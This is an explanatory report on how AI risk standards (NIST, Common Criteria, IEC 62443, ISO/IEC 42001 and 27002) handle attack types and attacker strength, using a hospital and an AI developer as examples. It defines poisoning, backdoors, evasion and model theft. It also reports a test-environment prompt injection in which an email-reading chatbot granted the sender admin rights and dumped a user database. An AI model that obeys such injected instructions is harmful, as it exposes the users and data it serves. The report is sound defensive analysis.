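# Generic and threat-specific security controls in AI risk management standards

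## Controls, types of attack and types of attacker

Organisations protect AI systems largely as they protect other software, by limiting who may log in, encrypting stored files, keeping records of access and vetting suppliers. Security specialists call each of these measures a control. Standards bodies publish lists of controls, with rules for choosing among them, so that a hospital or a bank doesn't have to devise its own from scratch. Most of the listed controls are generic, meaning that the same wording applies regardless of the type of attack, the attacker or where the system runs.

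Generically worded controls suit AI somewhat less well than ordinary software, because models are open to additional kinds of attack and a few are valuable enough to interest foreign intelligence services. Some standards writers therefore group controls by type of attack, others by how the system is used, and a handful by the strength of the attacker. Readers need some vocabulary to see what the generic wording leaves unspecified and which of these groupings supplies it.

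### Controls and standards

NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines security controls as safeguards or countermeasures that protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its information. This means that outsiders cannot read the information, nobody alters it or the system without permission, and both are available when people need them. NIST defines risk as a combination of the harm an event would do and the likelihood that it happens, so a control reduces risk by lowering one or the other.

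These invented examples show how controls can differ. "Restrict access to the model file" is a generic control. "Screen training data for planted examples" is an attack-specific control, since it makes sense only against someone who tampers with data. "Keep the model file from a team of ten skilled people with a year to spend and one stolen password" is an attacker-specific requirement, because it specifies the attacker but not the method.

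A baseline is a set of controls meant as a common starting point for many organisations. NIST publishes low, moderate and high security baselines for US federal systems. An agency rates how much harm a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do, and the highest rating determines the baseline. The agency does not need to consider at this stage who might cause the harm. NIST acknowledges that its baselines do not address insider threats or advanced persistent threats, which are skilled and well-funded intruders, often working for states, who stay inside a network for months. In NIST's view, an organisation that faces either will probably need further controls.

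Choosing those further controls is part of tailoring, which means adding, removing or adjusting the controls of a baseline to fit a case. Much of tailoring consists of setting values that NIST leaves to the organisation, such as the number of failed logins before an account locks. An organisation may also drop a control, but it has to record why. NIST's guidelines on digital identity list "specific threats to the organization" among the things to consider. An overlay is a published set of tailoring decisions for reuse across many similar systems. NIST suggests overlays for cloud services and industrial control systems, and also for particular types of threat, such as insiders and advanced persistent threats. The American scheme has therefore allowed for attacker-specific sets of controls since at least 2020.

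The verb used to state a control determines how binding it is. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publish many standards jointly, tell their committees to use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations (ISO/IEC, 2021). A requirement states criteria that someone can verify objectively, and an organisation that departs from them cannot claim to conform. ISO/IEC therefore forbid subjective phrases such as "sufficiently strong" in requirements. A recommendation suggests a course that the committee thinks particularly suitable, without ruling out others.

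Conformity assessment is an audit or test of whether an organisation or product meets a standard's requirements. Only "shall" statements count as requirements, so an auditor cannot fail a hospital for ignoring a "should". Under a management system standard, the auditor examines how the organisation runs processes such as assessing risks and choosing controls, and does not measure how well a product withstands attack.

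ISO and IEC write their standards through technical committees in which national standards bodies take part, and a joint subcommittee, SC 27, handles information security. Its guidance on managing risk, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), is generic in scope and applies to all organisations "regardless of type, size or sector". In Europe, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI write European standards, some of which become harmonised standards. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a harmonised standard, anyone who follows it is presumed to meet the law it covers. NIST is a US government agency, and US law and policy require federal agencies to use its baselines. Its documents are voluntary outside government, and ISO/IEC's are voluntary everywhere unless a statute or contract refers to them.

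### Two meanings of "threat"

People who call for "threat-specific" standards may want standards specific to threat events or to threat sources. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* distinguishes a threat event, which is what happens, from a threat source, which is who or what causes it. The guide gives the example of a server going offline, which could be caused by a denial-of-service attack, a malicious administrator, an administrator's honest mistake, a hardware fault or a power failure.

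A list of controls against data poisoning is specific to an event, while a requirement to hold off a foreign intelligence service is specific to a source. Covering a list of events is not enough to meet that requirement, because the service can try several types of attack and combine them. NIST also describes "threat shifting", in which attackers who meet a control may wait, pick another target, spend more or change their method. A good defence against one type of attack may therefore only lead a patient attacker to try another.

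The types of attack have fairly settled names, which *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) collected for NIST. In poisoning, the attacker interferes with training by planting or altering some of the training data, or by altering the model itself, so that the model later misbehaves. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears. Evasion happens after training, when the attacker changes an input slightly so that the model misclassifies it. For example, a vision system might classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

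Prompt injection works on language models because they receive their instructions and the material they read as one stream of text. The attacker adds instructions to that stream, either directly or through a web page or email that the model reads. In *STRIDE-AI*, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026) tried this in a test environment on a chatbot that read customer emails. After reading a complaint about an order containing injected instructions, the chatbot granted the sender administrator rights and printed the user database.

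Model theft covers two acts that need different defences. In model extraction, the attacker queries a model to work out details of its design or its weights, the learned numbers that make it up. An attacker can also break in and copy the file that holds the weights, then run the model at will. Vassilev and colleagues leave such break-ins to conventional cybersecurity, so a thorough list of AI attacks can still omit the most direct way to steal a model. Training data extraction is similar to model extraction but targets the data. The attacker uses well-chosen prompts to get a generative model to repeat parts of its training data.

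None of these definitions specifies how strong the attacker is. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's access and knowledge, but not by skill or resources. A black-box attacker can do little more than send queries, while a white-box attacker knows the training data and the model's design. A student and an intelligence service are therefore in the same class if both attack through the public chat window.

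Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz come closer with a likelihood score from 1 to 5. They give direct prompt injection a 5 because automated tools exist and the attack takes minimal expertise. They give poisoning the weights a 1 because it takes significant resources and no public tools exist. That ranking seems sensible for attackers on average, but it can be badly wrong for a particular attacker. A state service has the resources, and an employee who can already overwrite the model file hardly needs any.

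There is no attacker profile, which would describe the attacker's skill, resources, access and motive. NIST typically bases the likelihood of a deliberate attack on similar factors, namely the adversary's intent, capability and targeting. *NIST SP800-30 Risk Assessment Methodology*, an outline of the method by ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names, lists sample adversaries, including the trusted insider, the privileged insider and the nation-state.

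Attacker profiles do not have to name specific attackers. The US Department of Energy's *Categorizing Threat* contains generic profiles, graded by capability, so that officials can warn utilities about a class of attacker without using classified material. Older standards, such as the Common Criteria for IT products and IEC 62443 for industrial control systems, grade protection in a similar way. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls for AI standards to include attacker profiles suited to a system's value and exposure.

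Deployment context is distinct from both the type of attack and the type of attacker. It covers where, how and for whom an organisation uses a system, and what the system connects to. The same prompt injection, by the same attacker against the same model, may produce an odd paragraph if the model only drafts text for a person to read, but results in an unauthorised payment if the model can make payments. Context also determines how much risk people will tolerate, which is why Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend a tolerable level. Standards writers can therefore tailor controls to the attack, the attacker or the context, but tailoring them to one does not tailor them to the others.

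### A hospital and a developer

In a hypothetical example, two organisations adopt the same generic control, which restricts the people and programs that can read or change the model file. One is a hospital that has downloaded a free model and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on its own patient notes to summarise cases for doctors. The other is the developer of a frontier model, one of the most capable models, whose weights nobody outside the company holds. Each faces a criminal group with bought tools, an employee with legitimate access, and a state intelligence service.

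Theft of the weights in itself matters little to the hospital, because anyone can download nearly the same model. Tampering matters much more, since it could put false statements into summaries that doctors rely on. Leakage also matters much more, because the fine-tuned copy may have memorised patient notes. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz describe someone who repeatedly queries a medical model to reconstruct patient data.

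The developer also fears tampering, but it can restore a corrupted file from a clean backup, while it has no way to reverse a theft. Gekker and colleagues put the investment behind such weights in the billions of dollars.

| Attacker | Enough for the hospital | Enough for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal group with bought tools | Update software promptly, require a second login factor, close any route from the internet to the file, limit queries, keep a clean copy offline | Do the same, and also encrypt the weights, hold them on a few closely watched machines and cap how much data can leave those machines |
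| Employee with legitimate access | Let very few people replace the file, have a second person approve each replacement, guard the patient notes just as strictly | Let researchers run the model without being able to copy it, require two people for any export, vet those who can approve one |
| State intelligence service | Strip identities from the notes before fine-tuning, be able to work without the model, call on the national cyber agency, accept that some risk remains | Isolate the facilities, check the hardware, obtain counterintelligence and other government support |

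These answers are judgements, and a security engineer could dispute any cell. The answers for the criminals are nearly the same. Bought tools mostly exploit known weaknesses, and a group that relies on them will often move on when a target proves hard, so the generic control provides most of the protection needed if staff carry it out with ordinary care. The developer needs more mainly because its file is worth more effort to an attacker.

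The employee poses a different problem because the control allows access to people who need it for their jobs. Protection then depends on how few people have access and what each can do alone. The hospital's data specialist can probably open the original patient notes, so restricting access to the model file alone would protect an imperfect copy of the notes but leave the originals exposed. At the developer, the model file is the main target, so it makes sense to let researchers use the weights without having their own copy, even if this is less convenient.

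The two organisations differ when the attacker is a state service. Such a service might want a particular official's records or might want to disrupt care during a crisis. Either way, it would probably attack the hospital's main records system before the model. No regulator could sensibly expect a hospital to keep a state service out unaided, so "enough" security here means holding less data and recovering faster.

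An intelligence service that attacks an AI developer would be after the model weights. RAND, a US research institute, has a scale of security levels for AI developers. Gekker and colleagues estimate that, with private money, a company could reach the level that covers moderately sophisticated attackers in about a year, and the next level in two to three years. The top level, defence against states with billion-dollar budgets, would take at least five years and the active support of national security agencies, because only a government can designate classified sites or supply counterintelligence. These are expert estimates, and three of the authors disclose that they work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments to AI developers. The exact number of years is more open to doubt than the need for government help, given what the top level involves.

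NIST's baselines do not address insiders or advanced persistent threats. Even if both organisations adopted the high baseline in full, they would therefore still have to work out four of the six answers themselves.

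## Common Criteria and IEC 62443: grading protection by the attacker's strength

Standards bodies were basing security requirements on the attacker's strength long before the theft of model weights became a concern. Common Criteria, published as ISO/IEC 15408, does this for IT products such as smartcards, firewalls and operating systems, and IEC 62443 does it for industrial control systems, the computers that run power stations, water plants and factories. Under Common Criteria, a laboratory attacks the product and scores how much effort each successful attack took. The IEC 62443 committee defined four grades of threat in advance and listed more controls for each higher grade.

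### How Common Criteria scores an attack

A vendor that wants a certificate first writes a security target, which describes the product, its boundaries, its security functions and the threats they must withstand. The vendor also picks one of five levels of vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. An independent laboratory then tries to break into the product, acting as an attacker of the matching strength. Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) calls these strengths Basic (levels 1 and 2), Enhanced-Basic (level 3), Moderate (level 4) and High (level 5).

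The laboratory also searches more thoroughly as the level rises. At levels 1 and 2, evaluators need to know only what they could learn from security mailing lists and bulletins. From level 3, they also have to search conference papers and university theses, and at levels 4 and 5 they work through the design documents using a method fixed in advance.

When an attack succeeds, the evaluator adds up points for five factors. The total, called the attack potential, measures the effort that the attack requires.

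| Factor | What it measures | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Time to find the weakness, develop the attack and carry it out | Up to 1 day 0; 1 week 1; 2 weeks 2; 1 month 4; 2 months 7; 3 months 10; 4 months 13; 5 months 15; 6 months 17; longer 19 |
| Expertise | General skill with this type of product and attack | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Information about this particular product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
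| Window of opportunity | Access needed, in time or in number of samples | Unlimited or unnecessary 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none: attack impossible |
| Equipment | Hardware, software and tools | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke types 9 |

The sum falls into a band, and the band determines which levels the product can still claim.

| Points | Attack potential required | Highest level the product still meets |
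|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | AVA_VAN.5 |

One successful attack is enough to fail a product. If the vendor claims AVA_VAN.5 and the laboratory breaks in with an attack rated at 21 points, the product fails, although it would have passed at AVA_VAN.4.

These are the points in the 2022 edition, which is also published as ISO/IEC 18045. ISO/IEC (2026) replaced that standard in May 2026 and changed its annex on vulnerability assessment from guidance to a normative, or binding, part of the standard. The main changes that ISO/IEC list concern terminology and the evaluators' tasks. Not all laboratories have switched to the new edition. Combitech's *Current certifications* includes certificates with 2026 numbers that are still based on the 2022 edition.

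### One attack in full

The 2022 text works through a single attack, on a network whose terminals anyone can walk up to. Users log in with a number of four to six digits. No digit may repeat, and the system rejects runs such as 3456. The evaluator assumes the worst case, a four-digit number, which gives 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possibilities. Excluding the seven rising and seven falling runs leaves 5,026.

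A terminal locks for an hour after the sixth wrong guess, but the count resets after five minutes. An attacker can therefore make five guesses every five minutes, or 60 an hour, without locking it. On average, the attacker finds the right number after trying half the possibilities, or 2,513 guesses, which takes just under 42 hours.

The attacker needs no expertise (0), no inside knowledge (0) and no special equipment (0). The attack takes 42 hours, which scores 1 because it is between a day and a week. The published total is 1, but the example also describes access to the terminal as "easy", which scores 1 in the table, so the total should be 2. The "easy" rating is debatable, because it means less than a day of access and this attack takes longer. An evaluator could reasonably choose "moderate", for a total of 5, or "unlimited", since nobody controls access to the terminals, for a total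 of 1.

The disagreement does not change the result here, because all three totals fall in the lowest band and the login fails at every level. But the lowest and highest totals differ by four points, the width of the whole Enhanced-Basic band, so the same disagreement over a harder attack could decide whether a product passes.

The same table applies to the previous section's invented requirement to keep a model file from ten skilled people with a year to spend and a stolen password. An attack that really needed more than six months (19) of expert work (6) would score 25 before the evaluator counted knowledge, access or equipment. That is Beyond High, so a product could be vulnerable to it and still hold the top level. The top of the Common Criteria scale is therefore well short of the state attackers at the top of RAND's. However, points measure the effort an attack takes, not the attacker's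 resources. If the same team got in within a month using public information and ordinary tools, the attack might score only 10 or 11, and the product would fail at level 3 and above.

In principle, Common Criteria counts motivation as part of attack potential, but it assigns motivation no points. Motivation is hard to turn into a probability of attack, and it depends on how much the attacker values the asset, which is subjective. The vendor considers motivation earlier, when deciding which level is worth claiming.

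### Security levels in IEC 62443

The committee behind IEC 62443 started with ordinary IT security standards and found them insufficient for control systems, according to a guide by ISASecure, a certification programme for the series. The guide adds that attackers' "means, resources, skills and motivation" had grown significantly. The committee used the same four terms to define its security levels.

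| Security level | Type of violation | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or coincidental | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | Intentional | Simple | Low | Generic | Low |
| 3 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to control systems | Moderate |
| 4 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to control systems | High |

Teachers and vendors usually explain these levels in terms of familiar attackers. OT Security Notes (2026), a set of lecture notes, matches level 2 to disgruntled employees and "script kiddies", who run other people's attack tools; level 3 to hacktivists and organised crime; and level 4 to states. The manual for PLCnext, an industrial control platform, distinguishes level 2 from level 3 by the attacker's knowledge of the plant. Level 2 attacks often come from automated tools aimed at many plants at once, while level 3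 attackers may know the operator's industry, equipment and protocols.

An operator can assign different levels to different parts of a plant. It divides the plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with the same security needs, and identifies the conduits that carry data between them. A water company might put its office computers in one zone, its pump controls in a second and its emergency shutdown system in a third.

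The operator then assesses the risk to each zone and sets a target level. A product's capability level is the level it can support without extra measures when properly configured. The achieved level is the one the installed zone reaches, which may be lower if, for example, engineers have left default passwords in place. The part of the series that covers whole control systems defines only capability levels (iTeh Standards, *EN IEC 62443-3-3:2019*, 2019), so a certificate for level 3 capability does not mean that any particular plant has reached level 3. An operator whose equipment falls short of the target can make up the difference with other measures, such as a locked room.

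Levels can also differ across IEC 62443's seven foundational requirements: identification and authentication, use control, system integrity, data confidentiality, restricted data flow, timely response to events, and resource availability. The water company could set a high level for the availability of its pump controls and a low one for data confidentiality, since few people would gain much from knowing its pipe pressures.

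The first requirement in the part on control systems, which concerns people logging in, shows how a control grows with the level:

- At level 1, the system has to identify and authenticate every human user, but a shift of operators can share an account.
- At level 2, each person needs a unique identity.
- At level 3, anyone who logs in from an untrusted network also needs a second factor, such as a code from a token.
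- At level 4, everyone needs a second factor, even on the plant's own network.

Many other requirements grow in the same way. Wypior, in *IEC62443*, counts 30 additional requirements or enhancements between levels 2 and 3.

The definition of each level describes an attacker, but the wording of these controls does not mention one. An auditor at level 4 checks that every login has a second factor, without having to judge whether an intelligence service could get round it. If the service recruited an engineer with a valid login and token, the engineer's access would satisfy all four versions of the requirement. The committee has already decided which controls suit which attacker, and a plant's auditor accepts that decision. This makes the levels easier to audit than a Common Criteria score but weaker evidence of protection against any real attacker, because a level can be awarded without anyone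 testing the system as an attacker would.

### Criticisms and replies

The most obvious problem with the points is that they are subjective, and Common Criteria acknowledges much of this. It says the values are "not mathematically proven", lets an evaluator pick a figure between two entries, and lets the evaluation authority adjust the table for a given technology. It claims only that a score should give a better indication of resistance than no score. A certification body also supervises the laboratory, and evaluators must record their reasons, so someone else can at least challenge a figure.

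A more radical response is to stop scoring. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC TR 22216:2022* (2022) distinguishes attack-based evaluation from specification-based evaluation, in which the laboratory carries out activities prescribed in advance by the requirements for that type of product. Two laboratories are then more likely to agree, but, as with IEC 62443, the result no longer rests on a fresh estimate of how strong an attacker the product can resist.

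Scores also go out of date. Suppose an attack takes an expert (6 points) a month (4), with sensitive design information (7) and specialised equipment (4). It scores 21, so only products claiming AVA_VAN.5 fail. If someone then publishes the design details and a script that runs on a laptop, a layman can repeat the attack in an afternoon for a score of 0, and the product no longer meets any level, even though it has not changed. Ruiz Gualda (2009) raised the problem of public knowledge at a Common Criteria conference, in *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch*.

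Researchers have broken certified products. In 2017 a team led from Masaryk University showed how to compute the private keys of certified Infineon chips from the public ones, and Estonia suspended the certificates on about 760,000 identity cards. In 2024 Thomas Roche of the French firm NinjaLab extracted keys from security devices through a separate flaw in an Infineon library. That flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels.

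Defenders of certification can fairly answer that a certificate covers only resistance to attacks of a stated strength, based on what evaluators knew at the time. Roche's attack also needs physical access and measuring equipment, so most thieves could not carry it out. Still, evaluators missed the flaw in 80 evaluations. This suggests that laboratories working from the same list of attacks tend to miss the same flaws, so a second evaluation adds less assurance than it seems to.

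Evaluation is slow and expensive because skilled people have to search each product by hand. This matters most for software that changes often, since the certificate covers one version and each update produces another. A vendor may then have to choose between a patched product and a certified one. Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro discuss this tension for Italy's national cybersecurity agency in *Enhancing Vulnerability Management in Cybersecurity Certification*, and propose combining attack potential with CVSS, a common score for the severity of software flaws. Another response is to limit evaluation time, as in the European standard EN 17640, described in iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022). Vendors can then plan for the cost, but a laboratory that stops on a fixed day may miss what a patient attacker would find.

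### What made the grading workable

Attacker grading has worked best for smartcards. A card is small, its software is fairly simple, and its maker can rarely change it after issue, so an evaluator can come close to listing every way to attack it. Evaluation is also worth the expense, because many cards share secret keys and one extracted key can compromise a whole class of devices.

The smartcard industry also adapted the general method to suit its product. *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026) compares the two versions. GlobalPlatform is an industry body for secure chips and the software on them, and O'Donoghue chairs its group of attack experts. The smartcard version scores an attack twice, once for working it out and once for repeating it on another card, and adds the results. A card needs 31 points to reach the top rating, compared with 25 in the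 general table, so readers need to know which table a score came from to interpret it.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, publishes such methods for its certification scheme, including *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025) and *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025). The general method is technology-neutral and left too much unspecified for MILS systems, which keep software of different sensitivity apart on one machine, so the research project EURO-MILS wrote its own definitions and values for them.

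These methods depend on a fairly small community that shares its knowledge. In GlobalPlatform's group, developers, laboratories and certification bodies maintain a catalogue of attacks and agree how to rate them. Each member organisation may send at most two people, who need suitable expertise and must sign a non-disclosure agreement. The secrecy makes sense, since the catalogue would be just as useful to an attacker. The catalogue is only guidance, and laboratories must still make their own judgements.

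O'Donoghue says that because few other accepted methods exist, people apply the smartcard version outside these conditions, in places "it was never intended to be used". One example is the trusted execution environment, a protected area inside a phone's main chip. A phone is online, so remote attacks matter more than physical ones, and its maker patches it regularly. Each phone usually has its own key, so breaking one is tolerable, but an attack that scales to millions is a disaster. The smartcard factors do not capture that difference well. For example, counting destroyed samples is of little use when the attacker never touches the device.

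Attacks that combine several flaws are also hard to rate. O'Donoghue cites a published attack on such an environment that used four vulnerabilities in sequence. Working out each one scores only 6 to 8 points on its own, and the smartcard method barely covers how to rate the whole chain. Adding up the effort across the steps would raise the score. But Common Criteria warns that one vulnerability can also make the next easier to exploit, so a product that looks strong against each flaw separately may deserve a lower rating overall.

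GlobalPlatform is keeping attacker grades and trying to rewrite them for software. O'Donoghue sketches three levels, from an attacker with little expertise on the target, limited time and public tools to one with high expertise and significant time. How to evaluate software alone is still an open question, partly because there is so much code to search in a limited time. O'Donoghue also lists agentic AI, meaning AI that carries out long tasks by itself, as a "new topic" under the time an attack takes. If such agents find flaws quickly and cheaply, attacks will score fewer points for time and expertise, and unchanged products will lose levels.

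IEC 62443 relies less on elite laboratories than Common Criteria does. Its levels work because the operator knows its own plant, can divide it into zones and can set a different target for each. The committee could also assume a fairly stable set of equipment when assigning controls to levels.

### Early attempts with AI

The ISO/IEC working group that maintains Common Criteria is trying to extend attack potential to AI. According to ISO, the group's project 25959 would produce a points table for deep-learning image recognition in uses such as face recognition, self-driving cars and video surveillance. This is a sensible start because an image classifier has a defined input and output, and researchers have studied attacks on it for years. Language models are not the project's main focus.

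The project is at an early stage. In its *2026-03 Nuremberg WG3 Recommendation* (2026), ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3 asked experts to contribute further attack scenarios by May 2026 and scheduled comments on a revised draft for July. A catalogue of attacks helped make the smartcard method usable, and the group is still compiling one for this project. A companion project, 26160, which would adapt Common Criteria more broadly to evaluating AI functions, did not yet have a first working draft in March. The group also gave a framework for evaluating complex systems nine more months because it needed more time to discuss technical issues.

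*RMF* (2024) reports an independent attempt to measure attacks on machine learning in self-driving vehicles. It uses a case study to test indicators of the damage an attack does and the effort it requires. The attacker's effort could not be reduced to a single value, so users have to interpret four values separately. Common Criteria can give a pass or fail only because its committee agreed to add unlike things, such as months and expertise, and to set thresholds for the total. That agreement is partly a convention. A committee could adopt one for AI, but it would need enough experience of real attacks to choose weights that evaluators trust.

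The existing Common Criteria table would be severe on prompt injection. An injection that a layman can type into a public chat window in a few minutes scores 0 on every factor, so a chatbot whose vendor claimed it resisted such attacks would fail even AVA_VAN.1 if one worked. The vendor could avoid this by leaving prompt injection out of the security target, but the certificate, though valid, would then not cover one of the main risks of using the product.

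## ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894: leaving the choice of attacker to the organisation

Under Common Criteria and IEC 62443, a committee decided what strength of attacker each level should withstand. The main ISO/IEC standards on AI risk have no such levels. An organisation that follows these standards decides for itself which attackers matter, how much risk to accept and which controls it needs. An auditor then checks that the organisation made those decisions properly and carried them out.

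The central document, ISO/IEC 42001 (*Information technology*, 2023), is a management system standard for organisations of any size that provide or use AI products or services. ISO/IEC's AI subcommittee, SC 42, wrote it, rather than the security subcommittee, SC 27. Security is only one of its subjects, alongside fairness, transparency and data quality. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 23894, gives guidance on AI risk. For technical security, organisations mostly use ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002, which are not specific to AI.

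### From risk assessment to statement of applicability

To establish its context, an organisation first has to determine the purpose of its AI systems, its own role (developer, supplier or user, for example) and any outside issues that could affect how well it manages AI. ISO/IEC give law, culture, incentives and competitors as examples of outside issues. They also require every organisation to determine whether climate change is relevant, but the clause on context doesn't require the same for attackers. The organisation then sets risk criteria, which separate the risks it will accept from those it won't.

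The organisation then assesses the consequences each risk could have for the organisation, individuals and society, and estimates "where applicable, the realistic likelihood". It combines these into a level of risk and compares that level with its own criteria. ISO/IEC define risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which includes accidents and unexpected benefits as well as attacks. They let the organisation choose the method, but repeated assessments must be able to produce "consistent, valid and comparable results". A separate impact assessment covers how deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect people.

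The organisation determines all the controls it needs to treat the risks, then compares them with the reference list in Annex A to check that it hasn't left out any necessary ones. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, counts 38 controls in Annex A, under nine objectives. ISO/IEC say that the list is not exhaustive and that organisations can design further controls or take them from elsewhere. Annex A is therefore closer to a checklist for catching omissions than to a minimum level of protection.

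The result is a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. An organisation may exclude a control that it judged unnecessary in its own risk assessment, unless a law or other external obligation requires it. Designated managers then approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risk.

The controls are very general, with titles such as "Data provenance", "AI system recording of event logs" and "Alignment with other organizational policies". NIST matched the final draft of 42001 to its own AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary set of outcomes for organisations to aim at. It matched seven items to the outcome that an organisation evaluates and documents the security and resilience of its AI system. These items concern development data, roles, alignment with other policies, the impact assessment process, design documents,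 and objectives for responsible development and use, and none is a specific technical defence. The matching is rough, and event logs, which NIST lists under other outcomes, also help with security. Even so, an engineer trying to protect a model file would get little help from these titles.

### What ISO/IEC 23894 adds

ISO/IEC published 23894 in February 2023, ten months before 42001. CEN-CENELEC's *Information technology* (2024) is the unmodified European edition of 23894. The standard contains guidance, not requirements, and adapts ISO 31000, a general guide to managing any kind of risk, clause by clause.

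For three of the eight principles of risk management, the AI column in ISO/IEC 23894 reads "No specific guidance beyond ISO 31000:2018". One of the three is that an organisation should customise risk management to its own context, which a hospital and a frontier developer would need to do differently.

Other parts of the guidance are more useful. It recommends listing every place where the organisation develops or uses AI, and paying particular attention to project-level risk, since some AI systems are complex and unpredictable. It also recommends consulting widely, because an AI system can affect more people than its owner foresaw. Finally, it advises organisations to set up ways to spot "emerging risks, trends, technologies, uses and actors", where "actors" covers new suppliers and regulators as well as attackers.

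The annexes list common objectives and risk sources. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, a summary by the American National Standards Institute, gives eleven objectives, of which security is one, and seven headings for risk sources:

- complexity of the environment
- lack of transparency and explainability
- level of automation
- machine learning
- system hardware
- the system life cycle
- technology readiness

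These headings cover features of the system and its surroundings, whereas NIST's "threat sources" include hostile people. A hospital that worked down the list would ask whether its hardware might fail and whether doctors could understand the summaries. The security objective might lead it to consider attackers, but no heading would prompt it to ask who they are or how much they could spend.

### The security controls in ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002

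ISO/IEC 27001, the management system standard for information security, has the same clause structure as 42001 and also uses a statement of applicability. An organisation can gain a 42001 certificate without a 27001 certificate. 42001 makes only one other document binding by reference, a vocabulary of AI terms called ISO/IEC 22989. But ISO and IEC encourage organisations to combine their management systems and borrow controls from other standards.

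Organisations usually borrow controls from ISO/IEC 27002, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection — Information security controls* (2022). Its 93 controls (37 organisational, 8 people, 14 physical and 34 technological) include access control, staff screening, backups, logging and protection against malware. ISO/IEC calls the set "generic" and says that the choice of controls depends on what the organisation decides after a risk assessment.

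ISO/IEC also advise organisations to balance spending on controls against the business impact of incidents. This works well when the organisation bears most of the loss, but less well for a frontier developer, because a thief could use a stolen model to harm people who have no connection with the company. A developer that also follows 42001 has to assess consequences for society, but it still decides how much weight to give them.

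Some related standards are written for a particular industry or technology. ISO 27799 adds controls for health organisations, and others cover energy, telecommunications and cloud services. ISO/IEC 27090 is organised by type of attack on AI. None of these standards specifies how strong an attacker to defend against.

### Threat intelligence

Control 5.7 of ISO/IEC 27002, a generic standard, does direct organisations to study their attackers. SecAware's *Threat intelligence policy* (2022) quotes its guidance that information about security threats "should be collected and analysed to produce threat intelligence". The control is one of 11 that ISO/IEC added in 2022.

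URM Consulting's *The New Threat Intelligence Requirements in ISO 27001:2022* describes three layers of intelligence. The strategic layer covers the types of attackers and attacks, the tactical layer covers attackers' methods and tools, and the operational layer covers details of specific attacks. For the hospital, strategic intelligence might be that criminal groups are extorting more hospitals. Tactical intelligence might be that these groups get in with stolen passwords, and operational intelligence might be the internet addresses they used against a neighbouring hospital last week. The strategic layer is the closest thing to an attacker profile in these standards.

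The control is easy to satisfy. Talos' *Implementing an ISO compliant threat intelligence program* says a rudimentary programme needs only objectives, sources, a schedule for consulting them and a plan for using the results. An organisation could read a weekly newsletter, consider whether it would have detected the threats described and pass any recommendations to management. Talos, the threat research arm of the network equipment company Cisco, publishes such a newsletter and so has a reason to make compliance sound easy, but its reading fits the control's short wording.

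The control also does not require an organisation to base its actions on what it learns. Talos quotes its purpose as awareness of the threat environment, so that the organisation can take appropriate action, and notes that decision-makers choose the action. SecAware thought this too weak and wrote a policy template under which the organisation should also respond to the threats it finds. A developer could therefore correctly conclude that foreign intelligence services want its weights, yet choose controls that would stop only criminals.

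An organisation may also leave the control out if it justifies the exclusion in its statement of applicability. This is possible even though the control, a "should" in 27002, is a "shall" in the annex of 27001. ISACA's *A Guide to the Updated ISO/IEC 27002:2022 Standard, Part 1* makes the general point that the 27002 controls aren't mandatory for everyone, because some may not apply. In practice, few organisations could argue convincingly that they have no use for information about threats.

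### Two organisations, one kind of certificate

The hospital and the frontier developer from the first section could both obtain a 42001 certificate. Their paperwork might look like this:

| Step | Hospital | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Fine-tunes a free model and uses it to summarise cases | Trains a frontier model and sells access to it |
| Risks it will not accept | False statements reaching doctors unnoticed, leaks of patient notes | Theft of the weights, undetected tampering |
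| Attackers it plans for | Criminals, dishonest or careless staff | Criminals, staff, state intelligence services |
| Main security controls | Few people can replace the model file, a second person approves each change, staff strip identities from the notes | Researchers cannot copy the weights, two people approve any export, the company isolates its most sensitive machines |
| Exclusions from Annex A | The control on customers, because it supplies the system to nobody | None |
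| Risk that managers accept | A state service could probably get in, so the hospital keeps less data and practises working without the model | A very well-funded state operation might succeed until government help is available |

The difference in protection is sensible, because a standard that required the same controls of both organisations would either waste the hospital's money or leave the developer badly exposed.

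Suppose a second developer, with equally valuable weights, considers state services but rates theft by one as unlikely because nothing has happened so far. It plans only for criminals and staff, and its managers accept the remaining risk. An auditor could object that the assessment has to be capable of valid results and the likelihood has to be realistic, and that a lack of past incidents is weak evidence about intruders who try not to be noticed. But if the developer has documented its reasoning and followed its own process, the auditor has no minimum strength of attacker to hold it to. Both developers could hold the same certificate, even though a capable state service might need years to steal the first developer's weights and only weeks to steal the second's.

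### What an auditor checks

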